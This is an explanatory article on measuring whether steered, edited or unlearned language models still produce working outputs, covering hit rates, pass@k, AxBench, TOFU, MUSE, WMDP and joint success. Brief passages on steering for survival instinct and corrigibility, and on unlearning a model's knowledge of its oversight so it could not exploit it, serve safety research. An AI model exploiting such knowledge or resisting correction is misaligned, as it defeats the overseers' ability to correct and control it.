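# Do Steered, Edited and Unlearned Language Models Still Produce Working Outputs? How It Is Measured

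## Steering, editing, unlearning and working outputs

A large language model is a program that writes answers, essays and computer code by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine these predictions. To change how a trained model behaves, researchers can retrain it, which is expensive, or make a smaller intervention. Steering adds something to the model's internal computation while it generates text. Editing alters a few weights to change one stored fact, and unlearning trains the model to lose some material. Each intervention has a target, and counting how often the target appears in the output is fairly easy. Researchers need a separate measurement to check whether the code the model writes still runs or its answers are still true.

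In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered three code-writing models that normally default to Python towards C++ on problems that named no language. They measured the effect by having a second language model label each output as C++ or not. These labels don't show whether the code compiles or solves the problem, and Rahman and colleagues concede that their labelling does not fully measure correctness. A stricter check was possible because the problems came from *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that translates Python exercises and their tests into 18 other languages and includes a sandbox that compiles and runs each answer. Someone would have had to adapt the tests, though, because they call each function by name, and the steering study had removed the lines that give each function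 its name and inputs to avoid revealing the language.

### Steering: adding a direction to the activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of layer l on one token as

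h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here h is the token's list, a is what the layer's attention brings in from earlier tokens, and m is what the feed-forward block, a small network inside the layer, computes for that token. So h is a running total of the layers' contributions so far. These intermediate lists are the model's activations, and the model predicts the next token from the last of them.

Steering changes the running total partway up the stack:

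h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as h, and the steering strength α sets how much of v is added to h. In a toy model with two numbers per token, h = (1, 2), v = (0.5, −1) and α = 2 give h′ = h + αv = (2, 0). Every later layer then works from h′ instead of h.

The commonest recipe for v is a difference in means. Rahman and colleagues take one set of prompts that point to the target language and a matched set that point to the other, run both through the model, average the activations within each set at a chosen layer, and subtract:

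v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two sets share, such as the exercise topics, should mostly cancel. Any other systematic difference between them stays in v along with the language, which is one reason to expect side effects.

The early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B, one of which matches the behaviour. The researchers add the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt, or subtract it to suppress the behaviour. Larger multipliers made the text noticeably worse by the ratings of both human readers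 and the scoring model, so the researchers limited the range of the multiplier α.

### Editing: replacing one fact in the weights

A steering vector disappears when the researcher stops adding it. An edit stays in the weights. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, state the aim in two lines. If θ is the original model, θ′ the edited one and k the fact to change, then

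θ′(k) ≠ θ(k), and θ′(k′) = θ(k′) for every other fact k′.

The second condition is very demanding, since nobody can list every other fact, let alone test it.

The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, comes from Meng and colleagues. Their running example is the Space Needle, which an unedited model correctly places in Seattle and an edited model places in Paris. They treat one weight matrix W, in the feed-forward block of a middle layer, as a lookup table: a key k that stands for the subject goes in, and a value that carries its properties comes out. The key is the average activation at the last token of "Space Needle" across a set of short random lead-ins. An optimisation then searches for a value u that makes the model predict "Paris" while disturbing its general description of the subject as little as possible. The new matrix is

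W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (u − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The edited matrix W′ maps k to u, because W′k = Wk + (u − Wk) = u. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and the edit uses it to keep the values for other keys nearly the same as before. This is a least-squares guarantee about one matrix, and it does not extend to the text that the whole model generates.

Meng and colleagues score the edited statement (efficacy), a rewording of it (paraphrase) and an unrelated fact (specificity). All three tests use short completions.

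### Unlearning: a forget set and a retain set

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the correct text. The simplest form of unlearning, gradient ascent, runs this backwards on the material to be lost, which researchers call the forget set. On its own the procedure can wreck the model, so most methods add a second collection, the retain set, on which performance should hold. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the combined objective as

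L = L_f + λL_r

L_f falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. L_r rises if the model gets worse at the retain set or, in another common version, if its predictions there drift from the original model's. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two terms.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and the retain set covers the rest. Because the authors are fictional, no model can have learned about them from other data, and the researchers can train a comparison model without the forget set. They score forget quality against that model, and they score the remaining performance, which they call model utility, on the retain set, questions about real authors and general world facts.

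A good score on the retain set can overstate how much utility a model keeps after unlearning. Ren and colleagues report that utility falls less when the retain set resembles the forget set, as it does in TOFU. In practice, a developer may not know in advance what a user will ask to have removed, and so may not be able to prepare a similar retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) adds general text from Wikipedia to TOFU's retain set. This helps, but the TOFU data and the Wikipedia text are both still very different from the tasks people give a deployed model.

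### Why alignment researchers want these interventions

Panickssery and colleagues chose behaviours tied to worries about advanced AI, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang. On 50 held-out questions of this kind, adding the corrigibility vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute to run. Braun also reports that the effects vary a lot between inputs and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

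Editing can correct outdated facts and erase biases or private data without retraining. *CounterMoral* (2026) extends it to a model's moral judgements, using ROME and other editors.

The main hope for unlearning is that it can remove dangerous knowledge, for example about chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add a more speculative use, which is to remove what a model knows about its own training and oversight so that it could not exploit that knowledge. They doubt that unlearning can be a complete solution, partly because a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces of knowledge. Much of the dangerous knowledge is also dual-use, so removing it hurts legitimate work. Still, their definition of the goal requires that unlearning not affect performance on unrelated tasks.

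That requirement matters for safety as well as convenience. A model that produces only gibberish would pass any test that checks only whether it gives instructions for a weapon. A safety method also protects people only if developers deploy it, and Ren and colleagues regard lost utility as the most critical obstacle to deployment.

### What counts as a working output

An artifact is an output that somebody means to use, such as a program, a factual answer, a document or a finished task. It is functionally correct if it meets its specification. The hit rate of an intervention is the share of outputs that show the intended change, regardless of their other properties. For example, if the target was C++, a C++ program that does not compile still counts as a hit.

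A side effect is a change in anything other than the target. Measuring one requires a baseline, which is the same model run with the same prompts and decoding settings (the rules for picking each token) but without the intervention. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the intervention caused a failure or the model was already weak at the task. Choosing a baseline can take some care, as in the C++ case, where the unmodified model mostly writes Python on the same neutral prompts. A comparison with the same model asked in plain words for C++ would separate the effect of steering from the effect of using a harder language. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours shifts the others in three models, and finds widespread side effects that are often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour may strengthen a second, while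 steering towards the second weakens the first. Evaluators usually check for side effects only after steering, using a few hand-picked measures.

The standard way to check whether code is correct is to run it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, small checks that compare its output with a known answer. They rejected the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution because they found that wrong programs often resemble the reference more closely than right ones do. Cassano and colleagues give an example of why reading the code is not enough, in which the task is to return the largest negative and smallest positive number in a list, or "None" where there is no such number. The model's program looks careful because it sets the list of negatives to "None"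 when it is empty, but it then crashes when it tries to take the maximum of "None".

Chen and colleagues report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The evaluator draws n samples, counts the c that pass every test, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. The evaluator then averages over problems. With n = 10 and c = 3:

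- for k = 1, pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30;
- for k = 5, pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83, is biased and, for k above 1, too low on average.

The choice of k can hide harm. Suppose an intervention cuts the number of correct samples from 3 to 2 out of 10. Then pass@1 falls from 0.30 to 0.20, a loss of one third, while pass@8 falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. Pass@1 is the share of correct samples, so it is the relevant measure for a person who asks for a single program. It is still a main measure in work on code generation such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

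Passing the tests is evidence that code is correct but doesn't prove it. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to Chen and colleagues' benchmark and repaired some faulty reference solutions, and measured pass@1 dropped by up to 19.3%.

### Three kinds of check

Evaluations of an intervention differ most in how they handle correctness. The weakest judge only fluency, usually with an LLM judge, a language model that grades an output against written instructions. LLM judges are cheap and can grade things no unit test covers, such as tone, but they have biases. Panickssery and colleagues, who had GPT-4 score behaviours from 1 to 10, warn that scores can shift with the wording of the instructions. They rated a sample themselves and found good agreement with GPT-4, but the ratings measured how strongly an answer showed a behaviour, so the agreement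 is little evidence that a judge can spot code that would crash.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following. The paper's version of the AxBench overall score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from a judge, each 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the target concept, relevance to the request and fluency. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, which rightly punishes gibberish, but a fluent, relevant program that does not compile could still get full marks. Automatic measures of fluency are no more reliable. Cassano and colleagues found no strong correlation between perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, and the correctness of generated code.

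A better method is to test correctness on a separate benchmark. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat and gave it 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with each question reduced to two options. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, and they concluded that steering had no significant effect. That seems a little generous, because guessing scores 0.50 in this format, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance. The fall came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which is what a safety-minded developer would do. A separate benchmark detects broad damage, and Yang and colleagues run several, but it cannot show what happened to the outputs that count as hits. Picking one letter is also a much shorter task than writing a program, where the vector acts on hundreds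 of tokens in a row and one bad token can break the program.

The strongest design tests each output twice, once for the intended change and once for correctness. Only this design gives the joint success rate, which is the share of outputs that pass both tests. It takes more work because every prompt needs a specification and a way to check the output against it, and for essays or advice there may be no agreed test. With editing, the evaluator must also decide what counts as correct. If a model has been edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, a travel plan that sends the visitor to Seattle is factually correct but contradicts the edit.

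## What papers count as a successful intervention

This section covers the papers that introduced the standard benchmarks, because researchers who propose a new way to steer, edit or unlearn usually take their measures of success from an earlier paper. It also covers papers from 2025 and 2026 that apply those benchmarks, found by searching for papers that describe their scoring in detail. The sample is not random, so it can't show what share of the whole literature tests correctness. It may well favour careful papers, since careless researchers are less likely to explain how they scored their outputs.

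### Steering code towards a language or library

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a code model's tendencies, such as defaulting to Python, correspond to directions in its activations. They used CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and compared five pairs of alternatives. One pair was Python and C++, and the other four were libraries: PyTorch and TensorFlow for machine learning, STL and Boost for C++, Matplotlib and Seaborn for charts, and NumPy and CuPy for numerical work.

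For each library pair, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts that pointed to one library, 100 that pointed to the other and 100 neutral prompts that mentioned neither. The Python and C++ prompts came from 162 MultiPL-E exercises. Half of the prompts were used to choose the settings and the other half to measure the reported hit rates.

To choose a layer, the researchers added the vector at each layer in turn and counted the outputs that used the target:

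ℓ* = the layer ℓ with the largest M_ℓ

Here M_ℓ is the number of outputs that the judge model, Qwen3-32B, classifies as target outputs when the vector is applied at layer ℓ. The rule does not penalize a layer for producing broken code. If one layer gives 45 Seaborn programs, of which 20 run, and another gives 40, of which 38 run, the rule selects the first.

Without steering, the models rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy on neutral prompts. The steering vectors shifted all three models' choices substantially, and in CodeGemma they often determined the choice almost completely. Common targets were easier to induce than rare ones. The vectors often worked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option, though less consistently for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy.

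Rahman and colleagues also raised the steering strength α from 1 to 4.5 for Matplotlib and Seaborn in CodeGemma. Higher strengths produced more outputs in the target library, but beyond a moderate range the code became increasingly repetitive or incomplete. They did not run the programs or count how many still worked, so readers cannot tell at what strength the number of useful programs starts to fall. They also acknowledge that their judge has limits.

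That measure is reasonable for testing whether a preference has a direction, because even a broken Seaborn program is evidence that the vector pushed the model towards Seaborn. But the paper's conclusion also presents steering as a lightweight alternative to prompting or fine-tuning for controlling what a model generates, and anyone choosing between them would need to know how many of the programs run.

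### AxBench's three ratings

Many later steering papers borrow their scoring from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. One of its 500 concepts is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". For each concept, the researchers take ten general instructions from a collection called Alpaca-Eval and let the steered model write up to 128 tokens in reply. With ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f), the harmonic mean that gives the overall score is:

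overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

The harmonic mean of ratings 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, while the ordinary average is 1.67, because a weak rating lowers the harmonic mean more.

Wu and colleagues used three separate ratings because when they asked for a single combined one, the judge usually did not penalize a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They included a fluency rating because strings of relevant but incoherent fragments could otherwise score well.

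The judge's instructions are to rate the concept without regard to logical coherence, relevance by topic alone, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", and fluency without regard to completeness or informativeness. None of the three ratings measures whether the reply is true.

Under the written scoring instructions, a false answer can earn the maximum score. In an invented example, the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is "What is the highest mountain in the world?" The steered model replies, "The highest mountain in the world is Mount Tamalpais, which rises just north of the Golden Gate Bridge." This is false, since Mount Tamalpais is less than 800 metres high. But the concept appears naturally, the reply is on topic and the English is good, so the reply earns 2 on each of the three scores. The overall score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2, the maximum.

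Wu and colleagues print a real output from a model that they asked to explain natural selection while steering it towards the enjoyable-experiences concept. The reply opens with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and goes on to praise the participants, as if it were reporting on a conference. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give it an overall score of 1.2. The best method in the benchmark, which puts the concept in the prompt, averages 1.075 on the same model. That comparison is a little unfair, since the average includes replies that scored zero. But the prompted model's sensible reply to the same question scored 1.5, only 0.3 more than the nonsensical one, which is a small gap on a scale that runs to 2.

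The AxBench rule improves on counting only target outputs, especially in how it sets the steering strength. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept, choose the one with the best overall score on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five. A strength that produces gibberish should score close to zero and be rejected, whereas it could be chosen if only target outputs counted. Across the benchmark, prompting averaged 0.894, the best steering method 0.543 and a plain difference-in-means vector 0.239.

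Wu and colleagues also found that the relevance rating fell steadily as strength rose, for every method, and they describe this as harm to the model's capabilities. The rating is weak evidence for that, because it measures whether a reply stays on topic, not whether it is correct.

### How newer steering papers score their outputs

Open-ended writing graded by a language model is still "the standard setting for activation steering", according to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026). Newer papers tend to keep the AxBench ratings and change the judge. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses gpt-5.6-luna, with the concept rating measuring steering and the other two measuring how much steering degrades the output. It also rates whether a reply addresses the instruction, which is slightly stricter than whether the reply is on the same topic. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) aims to maximise the overall score. *Probabilistic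 Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) instead has its judge rate coherence from 1 to 5. A stronger judge may apply its instructions more consistently, but instructions that don't mention truth don't require it to mark down false statements.

Even the measured effect on the target behavior can depend on the test format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published vectors made by contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, on both multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing. The refusal vector greatly increased refusal in multiple choice but not in written answers. The sycophancy vector produced no gain in multiple choice but clearly increased sycophancy in writing. Poor judging is unlikely to explain these results, because the panel of three judge models agreed closely with human scores on 180 blinded responses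 (correlation 0.93).

Some papers check whether the steered model's answers are correct. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the AxBench ratings for concepts. For TruthfulQA, it instead scores the steered answers for truth and informativeness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. *Don't Lose Focus* adds a version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses between a true and a false answer, so no judge is needed.

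*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion, then runs three extra benchmarks: MMLU; MT-Bench, which grades conversations; and AlpacaEval, which here compares each steered answer with one from the same model unsteered. One honesty method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. According to the paper, this happened because the method corrects any token whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, and in this model neutral text falls there too, so the method alters ordinary answers that needed no correction. The same method did little damage when steering towards compassion, so testing only one target would have been misleading.

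### Editing: five measures

The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists five usual measures of an edit. Reliability, generality and locality match the three tests Meng and colleagues used, which check the edited statement, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact. Portability measures whether the model also gets the consequences of the edit right. If an edit changes the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the answer to "Who is the First Lady?" should change too. Fluency measures how varied the model's writing is.

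Zhang and colleagues merge reliability and generality into one figure, edit success. Some earlier work had measured only how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer. They rejected that approach because an answer can become more probable without becoming the one the model gives. If y* is the new answer and f(x) is the answer a model ranks highest for prompt x, then

edit success = the share of edited prompts where f_edited(x) = y*

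locality = the share of unrelated prompts where f_edited(x) = f_original(x)

Locality scores an edited model on its agreement with the unmodified model, whether or not the unmodified model was right, so a method that changes nothing gets a perfect score. In one test, the edit was supposed to make the model answer "I don't know" to questions about private information. A method called SERAC scored 0 for edit success and 100 for locality.

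The fluency measure is a weighted average of the entropies of the text's two-word and three-word sequences. For each length, the evaluator finds the share p of each distinct sequence and computes −Σ p log p. Text that repeats "Paris Paris Paris" has an entropy of zero because it contains only one distinct sequence of each length. The measure is good at detecting this kind of repetition, but it would also give varied nonsense a high score.

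None of the five measures covers general ability, so researchers test it with separate benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues apply five edits in a row and then run tests such as MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply up to 3,000 edits in a row before testing on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Their headline score after 1,000 edits is the harmonic mean of reliability, generality and locality. It leaves out portability, which arguably comes closest to measuring whether anyone could use the new fact.

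### Unlearning: three benchmarks

It is harder to say what a model should output after it has forgotten something. In the TOFU benchmark, the standard for the unlearned model is the comparison model that never saw the forget set. For each question, Maini and colleagues take a reworded correct answer and several wrong answers of the same form, and compute a truth ratio:

R = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the reworded correct answer)

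Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. For example, one question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, writes in, and the correct answer is historical fiction. If that answer has an adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong answers average 0.1, then R = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the model still favours the correct answer. A model that had never read about her would have less reason to favour it, so its ratio should be higher.

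Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two models' ratios across the whole forget set. The test measures the largest gap between the two distributions of ratios, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though a high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference.

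Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from three measures (the probability of the correct answer, a rescaled truth ratio and ROUGE-L) on each of the three collections of questions that the model should still be able to answer. ROUGE-L is the share of the reference answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Maini and colleagues use it as a stand-in for accuracy, but it can give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", a model that wrote "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8. The truth ratio partly makes up for this, since it compares right and wrong answers directly. Forget quality and model utility are still in use, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*.

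*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text and lists six criteria for success. The data owner wants the model not to reproduce the text, not to answer questions about it and not to reveal that it was in the training data. The company that runs the model wants it to remain useful, to cope with large forget sets and to cope with repeated requests. One of the paper's two tests uses the Harry Potter books as the forget set and material from a fan wiki about them as the retain set.

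Word overlap supplies most of these scores too. For verbatim memory, the evaluator gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the real one. For knowledge, the evaluator compares the model's answers with reference answers. The privacy score relies on an attack that tries to distinguish the forgotten texts from texts the model never saw. The attack's success, or AUC, is the chance that it ranks a forgotten text above an unseen one, and 0.5 is guessing. Then

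PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

With values of 0.60 and 0.50, the leak is 0.20, and the ideal is zero. Utility is the same knowledge score measured on the retain set, which catches crude failures. *GROM* (2026) reports that several older methods reduced memory of the forget set to zero on the news half of the benchmark, but two of them also reduced the retain-set score to 0.00 and 0.13, compared with an overall score of about 56 for the best method.

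The third benchmark, introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), tests dangerous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a set of roughly 3,700. An intervention succeeds if it lowers accuracy on these questions while scores on MMLU and MT-Bench hold. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes. A model might fall to that level because it has lost the knowledge or because it can no longer handle multiple-choice questions. MMLU has the same format, so it helps to distinguish the two, but it wouldn't show whether the model can still write a working program or a sound laboratory protocol.

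Ren and colleagues define utility much more broadly, as a model's ability to respond accurately to any input outside the forget set. They also distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that only suppress it. Testing the model's answers may be enough to support a claim of suppression, but a claim of removal also needs evidence about what remains in the weights.

### Why the measures are so narrow

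Part of the explanation is that testing takes a lot of work and money. AxBench uses 500 concepts, ten instructions and 14 steering strengths, which makes 70,000 replies for each steering method at each layer, and every reply needs three ratings. Yang and colleagues complain that existing steering benchmarks cover side effects only piecemeal, but while they run MMLU and TruthfulQA for all 500 concepts, they run a harder mathematics test for only 50. Writing new tests is also expensive. The WMDP questions cost more than $200,000, or about $48 each, and they are multiple-choice, which is among the easiest kinds of test to mark.

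Often there is no test for whether the output works. The Alpaca-Eval instructions are open-ended, and prompts that ChatGPT wrote to elicit a Seaborn chart don't come with a program to check the chart. This is a weaker excuse for not testing outputs from the Python and C++ prompts, because MultiPL-E has tests.

Some researchers steer a model to learn how it works, not to build a useful tool. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) studies what groups of neurons inside a model represent, and it scores steered text only on whether it expresses the intended concept and reads fluently. If strengthening a group makes the model write about a certain topic, that is evidence about what the group represents, even if every sentence is false. How often steering produces the concept is a suitable measure for this purpose, but it would be weak evidence that anyone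 could rely on the steered model's work.

The table compares eleven of these papers. "Same outputs" means that the researchers checked correctness on the same text in which they looked for the intended change. The last column shows whether the listed measures involve running code that the model wrote, and none do. The table leaves out the steering experiments that run the code, so readers can't judge from it how rare such tests are.

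| Paper | Measure of the intended change | Measure of correctness | Same outputs or separate test | Code run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Judge's yes-or-no label for language or library | None | Neither | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Concept rating, 0 to 2 | None; topic relevance and fluency only | Neither | No |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Concept rating; truthfulness on TruthfulQA | Truth judge, on TruthfulQA only | Same outputs | No |
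| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Judge's rating of the steered behaviour | None as such; ratings of 66 other behaviours | Neither | No |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Honesty or compassion in open-ended answers | MMLU, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Separate benchmarks | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Concept rating, 0 to 2 | MMLU, mathematics, TruthfulQA and others | Separate benchmarks | No |
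| Zhang and colleagues | Edit success | Portability and locality; MMLU, TriviaQA and others | Separate prompts and benchmarks | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability and generality | Locality; MMLU, GSM8K | Separate prompts and benchmarks | No |
| Maini and colleagues | Forget quality | Model utility | Separate questions | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Verbatim memory, knowledge and privacy scores | Word overlap on retain-set answers | Separate questions | No |
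| Li and colleagues | Lower accuracy on dangerous topics | MMLU, MT-Bench | Separate benchmarks | No |

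## The arithmetic of hit rates, joint success and sample size

Researchers who check correctness often report it separately from the hit rate. Readers usually can't calculate from the two numbers how many outputs passed both tests, even when both numbers come from the same outputs.

### What two separate rates imply

Let H be the hit rate, C the correctness rate and J the joint success rate, all for the same set of outputs. J can't be larger than H or C. To find the smallest possible J, count the failures. A share 1 − H of the outputs miss the target and a share 1 − C are incorrect. In the worst case no output fails both tests, so the failures take up (1 − H) + (1 − C) of the total and leave H + C − 1. Therefore

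max(0, H + C − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(H, C)

The figures in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) show how wide this range can be. Yan and Yao steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards secure Python code, either with one steering vector or with a second vector added for correctness, a method called DuoSteer. A program counts as a hit if CodeQL, which scans code without running it, finds no weakness of the type under test. GPT-4.1 judges whether the program does its job. One type is unsafe deserialization (CWE-502 in the standard catalogue of weaknesses), in which a program rebuilds data from an untrusted source in a way that can let an attacker run code.

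Without steering, 35.3% of the programs for CWE-502 were safe and 58.8% were correct, which on 51 tasks means 18 safe programs and 30 correct ones. The two groups might not overlap, or all 18 safe programs might be correct, so joint success could be anywhere from 0 to 35.3%.

Yan and Yao summarise the two rates by multiplying them, which gives 0.353 × 0.588 = 20.8%. That would be 10.6 programs, so it can't be the actual count. The exact relation is

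J = H × (share of the hits that are correct)

and the product HC puts the overall correctness rate in place of the second factor. The substitution is right only if the two properties are independent, which means that hits are correct exactly as often as other outputs are.

Whether an output is a hit and whether it is correct are often not independent, because a broken output can count as a hit. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a JavaScript function must store values in the header of a web response. A model that had received security advice wrote a function that accepted only a single language code. The function blocked the attack but also rejected legitimate lists of languages, so it passed the security test and failed the functional one. Even an empty file can count as a hit, since it contains nothing for a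 scanner to flag. Where such programs are common, hits are correct less often than other outputs, so multiplying the hit rate by the overall rate of correct outputs overstates joint success.

Multiplying the two rates can also give a joint rate that is much too low. Al Mamun and Uddin test security by running the program, so a program that fails to build counts as neither working nor secure. When they simply asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the code, 84.7% of programs worked, 81.2% were secure and 81.2% were both, which is the highest joint rate those two rates allow. Multiplying them gives 68.8%. For Gemma4, a smaller model, the measured joint rate was 49.9% and the product is 37.1%. The error therefore depends partly on how the checker treats broken code, and a reader can't correct for it from the two rates alone.

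AxBench's harmonic mean doesn't have this problem, because the benchmark combines the ratings of each reply before averaging over replies.

### Comparing a steered model with its baseline

Sometimes the ranges are narrow enough to show whether joint success rose. With DuoSteer, all 51 programs for CWE-502 were safe and 94.1% were correct, so joint success was 94.1%. Baseline joint success was at most 35.3%, so it rose by at least 58.8 points.

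The figures for path traversal (CWE-022), a weakness that lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, are less informative. Without steering, 67.1% of the 70 programs were safe and 72.9% were correct, so joint success was between 40.0% and 67.1%. With a single steering vector, 72.9% were safe and 54.3% were correct, so joint success was between 27.1% and 54.3%. Because these ranges overlap, joint success may have fallen by as much as 40.0 points or risen by as much as 14.3. The product of the two rates, which equals joint success if safety and correctness are independent, fell from 48.9% to 39.6%. A fall in joint success seems plausible because the share of correct programs dropped by 18.6 points, but concluding that from these figures requires assuming independence.

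The table applies the same calculation to DuoSteer on all five types of weakness that Yan and Yao tested.

| Weakness | Joint success without steering | Joint success with DuoSteer | Possible change, in points | Change in the product, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-022) | 40.0–67.1% | 31.4–61.4% | −35.7 to +21.4 | −5.9 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | 35.3–45.1% | 78.4–82.4% | +33.3 to +47.1 | +38.4 |
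| Code injection (CWE-094) | 0–25.5% | 0–27.5% | −25.5 to +27.5 | +4.7 |
| Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) | 35.3–41.2% | 52.9–60.8% | +11.8 to +25.5 | +17.2 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 0–35.3% | 94.1% | +58.8 to +94.1 | +73.3 |

Joint success certainly rose for three of the five types on the tasks tested, but a different 51 tasks might give a different answer. For certificate validation, Yan and Yao give a 95% interval of −1.9 to +37.1 points for the change in their product score, which includes a small loss. More tasks would narrow that interval but not the ranges in the table, which arise because the researchers did not count how many programs succeeded on both measures. They had both labels for every program, so counting these would have required no new experiments.

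*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) measured joint success, the share of answers that were both correct and in the language of the question, and this reversed the paper's result. The intervention removed part of a model's activations associated with language, to improve its mathematics in eleven languages. The version that helped accuracy most raised it from 62.80% to 65.75%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.82% to 80.58%. From those rates alone, joint success could be anywhere from 46.33% to 65.75% after the intervention, against 62.62% to 62.80% before it. It actually fell from 62.62% to 53.82%, a loss of nearly 9 points despite the gain of about 3 points in accuracy. A much narrower edit, which removed a single direction, raised joint success slightly, to 64.22%.

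Joint success can mislead in the other direction when the baseline almost never hits the target. Suppose steering raises the share of programs that use Seaborn from 2% to 90%, while the share that run correctly falls from 80% to 40%. Joint success rises from at most 2% to at least 30%, even though the share of working programs has halved. A claim that steering does no harm therefore also requires evidence about the change in correctness.

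### Joint and conditional pass rates

Work on secure code already has a standard measure of joint success. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced it along with CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 coding prompts that cover 34 types of weakness. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), the 2024 paper introduced the measure because earlier defences often created a false sense of security by producing code that was secure but useless.

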